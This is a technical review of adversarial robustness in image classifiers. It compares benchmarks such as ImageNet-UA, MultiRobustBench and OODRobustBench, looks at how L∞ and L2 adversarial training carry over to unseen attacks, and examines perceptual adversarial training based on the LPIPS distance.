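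| Attack | Budget | ResNet-50, L∞-trained | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 46.8 | 16.7 |
| PGD | 4/255 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 37.9 | 0.8 |
| Auto-PGD, both versions | 4/255 | 33.8 | 0.0 |

(Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 27.7% under the L∞ attack and a UA2 of 27.2. This is probably a copying error, since the eight separate accuracies average 27.7 and the re-test gives 15.3% for PGD.)

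DINOv2's apparent robustness disappeared under the stronger search, while the adversarially trained network lost only about an eighth of its accuracy. The PGD results had already suggested that PGD was missing damaging changes, because DINOv2 lost only 2.3 points when the budget quadrupled from 2/255 to 8/255, while the ResNet-50 lost 22.9. Auto-PGD on the same loss removed nearly all of DINOv2's remaining accuracy, so its adaptive step size and restarts from the best point probably made most of the difference.

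UA2 also relies on PGD with a fixed step size, so the score of a model without adversarial training could be much too high. There is some indirect evidence of this for DINOv2. Its accuracies on JPEG, snow, pixel and glitch are 14.3%, 14.2%, 17.2% and 17.7%, all close to the 15.3% that turned out to be spurious. The three other large networks without adversarial training in the main results score 0.0% on JPEG and at most 4.3% on snow. A plausible explanation is that PGD gets stuck on roughly the same 15% of images whatever the attack. If so, and if a better search succeeded on those images, DINOv2's UA2 would fall to about 12%, below that of ConvNeXt-V2-large.

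The evidence against the other large networks' scores is weaker. Plain PGD reduces ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin to 0.0% on pixels, so there is no similar sign that their gradients mislead the attack. But PGD may still fail on warps or wood grain, and much of ConvNeXt-V2-large's score of 19.2 comes from elastic (39.1) and wood (34.4). Adversarially trained networks probably have the most reliable scores, judging by the small drop for the ResNet-50, although that check also covered only pixel attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work use AutoAttack as a comparison instead of plain PGD. A natural re-test of UA2 itself would run Auto-PGD on the hidden variables.

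### Other test suites

*MultiRobustBench* covers more attack strengths than either edition of ImageNet-UA, but only on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types are L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, a colour shift, a small warp, the elastic attack, two versions of JPEG, and attacks limited by LPIPS, a learned distance between images computed from a neural network's internal activations. Like UAR, their competitiveness ratio divides a model's accuracy by that of a network trained on the attack, here a ResNet-18. They calculate the ratio separately for each of the 180 attacks and report the mean and the lowest.

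The highest mean was 67.76, for a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. The highest minimum ratio was 3.30, for a network trained on LPIPS-limited attacks. Because the ResNet-18's accuracy can't exceed 100%, that network's accuracy was at most 3.3% against at least one attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. Its union accuracy would be no higher, because union accuracy counts only the images a model classifies correctly under every attack.

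Dai and colleagues also use a stability constant to measure how abruptly robustness drops. It is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty between an attack used in training and others of nearly equal difficulty. The network with the best mean ratio had a constant of 1,901 and the runner-up, trained on L2 attacks alone, had 458, so the network that was best on average had the sharper drop just outside its training attacks. The suite doesn't yet cover ImageNet because running 180 attacks takes a lot of compute.

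Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues base the benchmark in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* on the methods people use to get banned pictures past the filters of online platforms. It has 22 alterations of ImageNet pictures, such as overlaid patterns, photographs pasted into other scenes, and style transfer. Defenders may train on 19 of them, and the other three are reserved for testing. None of the alterations uses gradients or outputs from the model under test. Instead, the researchers searched for settings that fooled one large network, checked by eye that at most 2 of 50 example pictures had become unrecognisable, and drew settings at random from a range around those values.

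The main score is union accuracy over the three test alterations, since a person trying to evade a filter can try several. Models choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog or bird, and each category counts equally. The best pretrained model, a ViT-Base that cuts images into 8 × 8 pixel squares, scored 86.6%, 89.3% and 71.5% on the three alterations, an average of 82.5%. Its union accuracy was 61.9%, almost ten points below its worst single result. Stimberg and colleagues report that Lp adversarial training did not help on their alterations. This agrees with Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks do worse than ordinary ones when nobody optimises the attack against them.

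In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, mostly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to find out whether accuracy under the attack used in training can predict accuracy under unseen attacks. Their score for unseen attacks is the mean accuracy under six: an Lp attack with the same norm but a larger budget, one with a different norm, two LPIPS-limited attacks, a colour shift and a warp. To save time, they replaced AutoAttack with a method that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

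Accuracy under the training attack predicted accuracy under other Lp attacks well. R², the share of the variation between models that a fitted straight line explains, was above 0.7 in every setting. Accuracy under the training attack also predicted resistance to the colour shift. For CIFAR-10 models with L∞ training, however, R² was close to zero for the warp and for one of the LPIPS-limited attacks, so a published L∞ score can't replace a test on these attacks. The model with the highest L∞ accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 70.7%, averaged 35.8% on the six unseen attacks. The model in 70th place, with 53.8%, averaged 46.2%.

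Li and colleagues use the fitted line to define adversarial effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on unseen attacks minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on the training attack:

R′(f) = R_unseen(f) − β(R_seen(f))

Here β is the line. Effective robustness separates models that generalise unusually well from models that are simply more robust to everything. It doesn't replace the raw score, because a model can have high effective robustness and still fail on most images. Extending the line to a hypothetical ImageNet model with 100% accuracy under the L∞ attack used in training gives a prediction of 52% on the six unseen attacks. No existing model comes close to 100%, so this is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that future defences follow the same trend as the 706 models.

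## What training against one Lp attack does for attacks never seen

Training against one Lp attack makes a network more robust to attacks it wasn't trained on, but much less robust than training on those attacks would. How much robustness carries over depends on the norm and the training budget. Most of the evidence comes from ResNet-50 networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested for the two versions of their paper.

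### The 48-model study

For the early edition, the team trained 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth ImageNet class. They trained each network against one attack (L∞, L2, L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow or Gabor) and tested it against all eight. For each training batch, they drew the attack budget at random between zero and the maximum ε, so a network trained with a maximum ε of 32 also trained on many mild attacks.

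The table gives the results for the two common norms. L∞ budgets are in steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and L2 budgets are on the 0 to 1 scale. The L∞ and L2 scores are UAR values, so a score of 100 means a model is as accurate under that attack as networks trained on it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ | Score on L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
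| L∞, 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 0.6 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| L2, 1.2 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

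L∞ training at ε = 4 raises mUAR from a standard network's 14.0 to 42.3. At larger ε, the score on L∞ keeps rising, to about 88, while mUAR falls to 31.8, about the same as at ε = 1. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose the network trained at ε = 16 and lose about five points of mUAR. The score on L2, another attack on pixel values, also falls, from 73.6 to 41.9, so the loss isn't confined to unusual attacks such as snow.

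L2 training reaches an mUAR of 50.7 and stays there when the budget doubles. The early team reports substantial gains over a standard network on elastic, Gabor, snow and every other attack except fog. They don't explain the exception. Thick fog lowers contrast across the whole picture, which might hurt a network that relies on strong contrasts, but the team did not test this. Even the best L2 network has only about half the accuracy of networks trained on the attacks themselves, and adding L∞ attacks to its training raised mUAR by just 0.2.

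L2 training has an advantage over L∞ training only when the developer trains against fairly strong attacks. To compare the two norms at the same clean accuracy, we can estimate the L2 mUAR by drawing a straight line between the L2 networks on either side of each L∞ network. At ε = 1, the L∞ network has an mUAR of 30.7 and the L2 estimate is 30.6. At ε = 4, where the L∞ network has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, both are 42.3. The two norms therefore give about the same mUAR for the first three points or so of lost clean accuracy, but the gap then grows quickly. At a clean accuracy of 79.8%, the L∞ network has an mUAR of 42.2 and the L2 estimate is 48.6. At 70.8%, the L∞ network has 31.8 and the L2 estimate is about 50.6.

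Training on elastic warps also stops carrying over at large budgets. As the training budget rose from 2 to 8 pixels, the score on elastic attacks rose from 68 to 91, while the score on L∞ fell from 37 to 31. L1 training behaved more like L2 training. As its budget quadrupled, the score on L1 rose from 70 to 87 and the score on L∞ rose from 50 to 59. Heavy specialisation can therefore occur with attacks other than L∞, but it did not occur with every attack within the budgets tested.

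These comparisons could mislead if the budgets for different norms don't match, and no L2 budget is clearly equivalent to an L∞ budget of 8. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), an earlier paper from much of the same team, Kang, Sun and colleagues looked for conclusions that don't depend on the match. They ran 32 attacks of five types (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic) against adversarially trained ResNet-50s, comparing L2 budgets from 1.2 to 18.8 with L∞ budgets from 1 to 16. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. This held at every budget where L∞ training was useful, so it doesn't depend on how they paired the budgets. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single network trained with an L2 budget of 18.8 did about as well as the best L∞ network for each attack, or better.

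Kang and colleagues also found that elastic training at budgets of 4 pixels or more generally improved accuracy against large warps and reduced it against every other attack. The early edition repeated part of its grid with new random seeds and found only minor differences, so chance is unlikely to explain the main pattern.

### The same comparison on full ImageNet

The later edition scores networks on all 1,000 classes by UA2, the average accuracy over the eight core attacks. These are the ResNet-50 results of Kaufmann and colleagues.

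| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| L2, 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L2, 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| L2, 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |

(The rows for L∞ at 2/255 and L2 at 1 are identical in both columns, which is probably a copying error in one of them.)

L2 training again does better than L∞ training. At a clean accuracy of about 63%, L2 training gives a UA2 of 12.2 against 7.9 for L∞, and at about 55% it gives 13.9 against 10.0. Both methods greatly reduce clean accuracy. The L2 network at 55% loses 20 points of clean accuracy to gain 12.3 points of UA2, and it still mislabels about six images in seven on average across the attacks.

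UA2 rises with every increase in the L∞ budget, but these networks were trained with budgets only up to 8/255. In the early edition, mUAR was flat between 4 and 8 and fell only at 16 and 32, so the later results neither confirm nor refute that decline.

The average also does not show where the advantage of L2 comes from, so the next table splits the UA2 of the two most heavily trained networks into its eight parts, in per cent.

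| Attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The whole difference between the two networks' averages comes from JPEG. Without it, the L∞ network would average 10.4 and the L2 network 10.2. JPEG is also the core attack closest to an ordinary pixel attack, so the L2 network's advantage is against the unseen attack most similar to the one it was trained on.

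The reason may be geometric. Apart from colour conversion and the scaling of the weights, the cosine transform in JPEG works like a rotation and leaves straight-line distances unchanged, so a limit on the weights also limits the L2 size of the pixel change. It limits the largest change to a single pixel much less tightly, because several wave patterns can add up at one point, and L∞ training may not prepare a network for such peaks. But geometry can't be the full explanation, since the larger networks with L∞ training at 4/255 keep 39% to 53% accuracy on the same JPEG attack. The ResNet-50's weakness may come from its larger budget or from the network itself.

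The early edition's result could partly have the same cause, because its mUAR includes both JPEG and L1. The best L2 network leads the best L∞ network by 8.4 points of mUAR, or about 50 points summed over the six attacks. Leads of 25 points each on JPEG and L1 would produce that gap. Kang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for a broader advantage because it also covers elastic attacks, but it doesn't include fog, snow or Gabor.

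### Smaller datasets

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared the two norms on ImageNet-100 under the later attacks. A ResNet-50 with standard training had a UA2 of 3.2, compared with 17.5 after L∞ training at 8/255 and 25.0 after L2 training at 18.8. The L2 network had lower clean accuracy than the L∞ network (71.6% compared with 79.7%), so part of its lead reflects heavier adversarial training.

Two comparisons on CIFAR-10 differ on whether L2 or L∞ training scores higher. In one, L2 training at ε = 1 scored 45.8 and L∞ training at 8/255 scored 41.5. In the other, L2 training at ε = 2 scored only 21.4 and L∞ training at 8/255 scored 39.8. The L2 network in the second comparison kept a clean accuracy of 95.5%, almost the same as a standard network's 95.8%, which is implausible for training at so large a budget. Its true budget was probably much smaller than the paper states.

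The gap between the norms disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues tested networks trained on about 50 million generated CIFAR-like images, a thousand times the size of the original dataset. L2 training at 0.5 gave a UA2 of 51.2, and L∞ training at 4/255 gave 51.5. This suggests that extra data helps L∞ training generalise, but the budgets were also half as large, and the early edition found little difference between the norms at small budgets. The smaller budgets alone may explain the result.

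*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020), from a separate group, tested attacks from the early edition on a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers. Training the network against L∞ attacks at 8/255 raised its accuracy from 0% to 46% on the standard JPEG attack, from 12.5% to 19% on Gabor and from 0% to 11.5% on snow. The snow result is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The test used only 200 images, so the Gabor gain could be partly chance, but the JPEG gain is far too large for that. The results fit the view that L∞ training carries over mainly to attacks that resemble pixel noise, although the ImageNet ResNet-50 with L∞ training did well on snow and badly on JPEG. Which unseen attacks the training helps against seems to depend on the network and dataset as well as on the norm.

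### Why the norm and the budget might matter

The early team argues that mUAR falls because L∞ training at large budgets begins to fit L∞ distortions heavily, at the expense of generalisation. Their evidence is that one curve rises while the other falls. They did not examine what the networks had learned, so "overfitting to the training norm" describes the pattern but is only a guess about its cause.

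The loss of clean accuracy can't explain the decline by itself, although a network that makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures will also make more on altered ones. The L2 network at 18.8 has a lower clean accuracy than the L∞ network at 32 (68.3% against 70.8%) but a much higher mUAR (50.5 against 31.8).

A third possibility is that some kinds of robustness conflict. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh prove that this happens in an artificial task with two classes. Each input is a grid of numbers, one of which indicates the class strongly while each of the others indicates it weakly.

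1. A classifier that relies on the strong number can withstand small L∞ changes, because they are too small to reverse it.
2. An attacker who may rotate or shift the grid can move the strong number to a different place and hide it among the others. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, it can land in any of 49 positions.
3. A classifier can resist the shifts by ignoring those positions and adding up the faint numbers, whose order doesn't matter. A small L∞ change applied to all of them can then cancel the signal.

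For this task, a model can hardly be robust to both L∞ changes and shifts, however well it is trained. The conflict may be milder for real photographs, which have many strong cues. The proof shows that poor carryover isn't necessarily caused by poor training, but it doesn't show what caused it in the ResNet-50s.

The sizes of the perturbation sets offer a simpler partial explanation for why L2 training carries over better. An L2 budget of 9.4, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, allows each value to change by about 6 steps, so the L2 set contains every L∞ change of up to 6 steps. It also contains changes that move 88 values by the full range, which no L∞ budget in the study allows. A network trained on this set has to resist both small changes to every value and large changes to a few. This fits the network's L∞ score of 79.6, which is higher than the 72.1 of the network trained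 on L∞ itself at 4 steps.

This argument covers attacks that stay near the L2 set, such as L1 and perhaps JPEG. It doesn't cover warps, since moving a sharp vertical edge by one pixel produces an L2 change of about 25.9, more than any L2 budget in the table. Any robustness that carries over to large warps must come from what the network learns, not from the warps being inside the L2 set. Neither group ran an experiment to separate these two effects.

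### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that carryover is limited, though it adds little to the comparison of L2 with L∞ on large networks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, start from the premise that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks. They also prove a bound on the gap between a network's average loss under two attacks, A and B. With high probability,

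L_A − L_B ≤ M · (1/n) Σᵢ [ d_A(xᵢ) + d_B(xᵢ) ] + D

d_A(x) is the greatest straight-line distance that attack A can move the network's raw class scores for image x, and d_B(x) is the same for attack B. M limits how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If B is the training attack, training tends to keep d_B small, but nothing directly limits d_A. The bound identifies a quantity that would have to stay small for robustness to carry over well, but it doesn't predict which norm does better. Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and used the bound to design a training penalty.

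Purification, an alternative to adversarial training, cleans an image before it is classified. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks resist mainly the attacks they trained on, whereas purification generalises better. The paper proposes its own purification method, so the comparison may be biased in purification's favour, but its finding about adversarial training agrees with the others.

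An L1 attacker can put the whole budget into a few pixels or spread it thinly. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped the change to any single value and looked for the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its successes. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, capping an L1 version of Auto-PGD cut the median largest change from 0.46 to 0.016, about 4/255, and the attack spread its changes over far more values. Against L∞-trained XCiT networks, a kind of vision transformer, the same attack met the 95% criterion only without a cap, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

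This is what one would expect if L∞ training blocked faint, widespread changes but not concentrated ones. But a second L1 attack, SLIDE, met the 95% criterion with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 4/255 on ImageNet. The criterion compares each attack with its own uncapped version, so an attack that is weak even without a cap could pass easily. The result from the first attack is therefore only suggestive, and SLIDE does not confirm it.

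### Lp accuracy as a guide to unseen attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues find that accuracy under Lp attacks correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained models, though they show this in a plot and give no correlation coefficient. Four models from their main results show how rough the relation is. The L∞ column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Training | L∞ accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
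| ConvNeXt-Base | L∞, 4/255 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-Base | L∞, 4/255 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 34.1 | 13.9 |

L∞ accuracy correctly separates the two larger, newer networks from the two ResNet-50s. Within each pair, though, the network with the lower L∞ accuracy has the higher UA2, so a developer using L∞ accuracy to choose between two similar networks could easily be misled. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, accuracy under the training attack barely predicted accuracy under warps.

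The larger exceptions are networks without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0.0% accuracy under the L∞ attack and a UA2 of 19.2, and a large Swin transformer has 0.0% and 16.2. Both beat the L2-trained ResNet-50 on the unseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need Lp robustness to score well on unseen attacks. DINOv2 is their strongest example but also the least certain, because a better search might lower its UA2 score. ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin are more reliable examples, but their high clean accuracy (87.3% for ConvNeXt-V2-large, against 56.1% for the ResNet-50) substantially raises their scores on any attack that doesn't fully succeed.

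## Adversarial training with a perceptual distance

An attacker can alter an image with warps, colour shifts or pixel noise, but the result must look like the original to pass unnoticed. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore proposed training a network against every image that looks the same as the original, instead of against one kind of change, so that the defender would not need to guess the attack.

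Suppose d*(x, x′) measures how different two images look to a person, and ε* is the largest difference that people fail to notice. The perturbation set is every x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. Small Lp changes and small warps fall almost entirely inside it. A bright sticker beside the object falls outside it, even though the label stays the same, so the method doesn't target such attacks. Nobody can compute d*, and asking people during training would be far too slow. Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS, a distance that Richard Zhang and others published in 2018.

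### The LPIPS distance

LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in a convolutional network. At each chosen layer, every position in the image has one activation per filter.

1. Divide each list by its L2 length, so that every list has length 1.
2. Divide again by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of the layer's grid. Otherwise the layers with the finest grids would dominate.
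3. Join the results from all the layers into one long vector, φ(x).

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Zhang's original version of the distance also weights the filters to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because the distance matches human perception well without them.

They usually measure distance using activations from five layers of AlexNet, a small network from 2012. These activations are never negative, so two activation vectors scaled to length 1 can be at most √2 apart, and the largest possible distance over all five layers is √10, or about 3.2. The most common bound in the experiments is 0.5. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all layers and positions corresponds to turning each vector by about 13 degrees.

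An altered image x̃ counts as a successful attack if the classifier mislabels it and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the neural perceptual threat model, where a threat model specifies what the attacker may do. To check whether one bound could cover many attacks, they measured images from five kinds of attack. The Lp distances varied enormously between kinds, while the LPIPS distances were similar. An L∞ or L2 bound large enough to cover all five would ruin the network, but a moderate LPIPS bound might cover them.

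### What people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against human vision using crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second, and said whether the images were the same or different. The team collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table gives the percentage of altered images that they called different.

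| Attack | Medium strength | Large strength |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 and 8/255 | 11 | 39 |
| L2, 4.7 and 9.4 | 12 | 51 |
| JPEG | 16 | 51 |
| Warp (Xiao and others, 2018) | 17 | 37 |
| Recolouring | 42 | 75 |
| Perceptual PGD, LPIPS 0.5 and 1 | 9 | 25 |
| Lagrangian attack, LPIPS 0.5 and 1 | 27 | 45 |

The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated strongly with how often people noticed the changes (r = 0.94, with AlexNet). Even a network with random weights gave a distance that matched human judgement better than L2 did. But the 0.94 correlation is between averages over many images, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a particular change.

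The last two rows suggest that LPIPS only roughly predicts how often people notice an attack. Both attacks have the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, yet people noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often as Perceptual PGD, possibly because Perceptual PGD uses less of the allowed distance. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the Lagrangian attack's images as imperceptible, but workers noticed the changes more than a quarter of the time.

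### Searching inside an LPIPS bound

An LPIPS bound is harder to enforce than an Lp budget because a neural network, rather than a simple formula, defines its boundary. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that work with an LPIPS bound. Both try to maximise a margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one.

Perceptual PGD follows the pattern of ordinary PGD, a step uphill and then a projection. For a small change δ, the activations move by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of LPIPS length η solves

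maximise gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

and the solution points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Under an L2 budget the best direction would be g itself. The extra factor favours directions that change the loss a lot and the activations little. For a 224 × 224 image, JᵀJ has 150,528 rows and as many columns, far too many to invert, so the attack approximates the answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of the matrix with a vector. If the step leaves the bound, a version of Newton's method pulls the image back, usually in two or three iterations.

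The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

so a change inside the bound costs nothing, and one outside it costs more the further out it goes. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs gradient steps whose LPIPS length shrinks from ε to ε/10. If the image ends up outside the bound, it multiplies λ by ten. It does this five times in all and finally projects the image back if necessary. In nearly every test LPA was stronger than perceptual PGD.

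LPA is too slow to run on every training batch. Fast-LPA makes a single run, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. Some of its images therefore exceed the bound, so it is unsuitable for testing a model but can still be used to train one.

### One training step

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training and changes the set inside it:

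min over θ of E(x,y) [ max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

One step goes as follows.

1. Run the batch through the network without any attack, and pick out the images it labels correctly. The step attacks only these.
2. Add a little random noise to each of them and run ten steps of Fast-LPA against the current network.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the resulting batch, with the original labels.

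The first item protects clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, attacking every image instead lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5% but raised union accuracy over four attacks from 21.9% to 26.8%.

When the distance comes from the model's own activations, ten steps of Fast-LPA take 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 10 of each for ten steps of PGD. Training a ResNet-50 took about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and about five days on four cards for ImageNet-100.

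### The model's own activations or a fixed network's

The network that defines φ can be the classifier being trained, which Laidlaw and colleagues call self-bounded, or a separate network with fixed weights, which they call externally bounded. In the self-bounded version, the distance changes after every update. The early attacks are still reasonable because distances computed with even untrained networks match human judgement fairly well.

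On CIFAR-10, the version with a fixed AlexNet had a higher union accuracy than the version with the model's own activations, 27.8% against 21.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues attributed this to the larger bound they had used for AlexNet, ε = 1 instead of 0.5. With a bound of 0.7 for AlexNet, roughly equivalent to 0.5 for the model's own activations, union accuracy fell to 16.7%. On ImageNet-100, the model's own activations did better, with 32.5% against 25.5%.

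The choice of network for measuring distance matters much more when someone attacks the finished model. Laidlaw and colleagues ran LPA on a PAT-trained ImageNet-100 network twice, using its own activations with a bound of 0.25 and AlexNet's with a bound of 0.5. They consider these bounds about equal because AlexNet's distances are about twice as large. Depending on the projection method, the network kept 39.6% or 53.8% accuracy when the bound used its own activations, but 4.2% or 2.4% when it used AlexNet's. The network had learned to resist changes that are small by its own measure, but this protected it very little against changes that are small by AlexNet's, even though both distances track human vision.

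The results are also sensitive to the exact bound. Self-bounded PAT reached its 21.9% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5 and Fast-LPA training images that often exceeded that bound. Projecting the images back inside the bound reduced union accuracy to 5.8%, and lowering ε to 0.4 without projecting them reduced it to 4.9%. Most of the loss was on warps. A developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell which bound is large enough.

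### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

All the models are ResNet-50s. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 1, along with the warp, the recolouring attack and LPA at 0.5. Union accuracy in the table covers every attack except LPA, and all figures are in per cent.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warp | Recolour | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
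| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT loses a good deal of Lp robustness but gains much more robustness to warps, against which Lp training barely helps. Training on all four attacks at once reached at most 21.4% union accuracy and took four times as long as PAT.

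PAT even beat networks trained on the warp and recolouring attacks, which scored 53.9% and 65.0% on the attacks they were trained on. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled those networks' training budgets, the scores rose to 76.1% and 81.2%, above PAT's, so the first comparison probably understated what targeted training can do.

The ImageNet-100 tests use the medium attack strengths from the human study and add a JPEG attack. A network with standard training reached 89.1% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 2.4% under recolouring and 0% under every other attack.

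| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolour | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own activations | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The L2 row and the last row are almost the same in four columns (clean, L∞, L2 and JPEG), so PAT with AlexNet is in effect L2 training plus extra resistance to warps and recolouring. That extra resistance doubles the union accuracy, because the L2 network is weakest against those two attacks. PAT's lead is much smaller on a plain average over the five attacks, where the L2 network scores 39.5% and the two PAT networks score 44.7% and 46.4%.

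The best of these networks has only 2.4% accuracy under LPA, so PAT is far from achieving its goal of robustness to every attack within a small perceptual distance. It still helps against narrower attacks, and the networks that did best against LPA also had the best union accuracy.

PAT also helped a little with random corruptions on ImageNet-100. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the extra errors that corruptions cause beyond a model's errors on clean images, relative to AlexNet's. Standard training scored 0.55, L2 adversarial training 0.41 and self-bounded PAT 0.37, where lower is better. This measure favors adversarially trained networks because it ignores the clean accuracy they lose. Kaufmann's group had found adversarially trained networks worse than an ordinary one on total errors for corrupted images.

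### An independent test

Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT with their eight core attacks, none of which Laidlaw's team had used in the same form. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 trained with PAT had a UA2 of 26.2 and a clean accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 25.0 and 71.6% for the best Lp network, which was trained on L2 attacks. (The body of the paper gives the best Lp score as 22.6, but its table of results has 25.0.) With only one network of each kind, the 1.2-point lead in UA2 could easily come from differences between training runs. PAT's higher clean accuracy strengthens the case for it, since an L2 network trained with a smaller budget to reach 75% clean accuracy would probably have a UA2 below 25.0.

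Two differences account for much of the gap between the doubling of union accuracy in one paper and the gain of about a point in the other. First, UA2 is an average, and PAT's lead over L2 was already much smaller on averages than on union accuracy. Second, PAT's gains over L2 came from warps and recolouring. Only one of the eight core attacks, elastic, is a warp like the one Laidlaw's team used, and none shifts the colours of the whole image smoothly. Several others, such as snow and kaleidoscope, make plainly visible changes, and there is no particular reason to expect training on imperceptible changes to help against them.

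### How unseen the test attacks were

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) object in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS attack is the strongest that Laidlaw's team tested and already contains a large part of the others. They define an attack as unforeseen only if it allows every perturbation allowed in training and more. If most L2 changes and warps already lie inside the LPIPS bound, robustness to them is partly robustness to the training attack.

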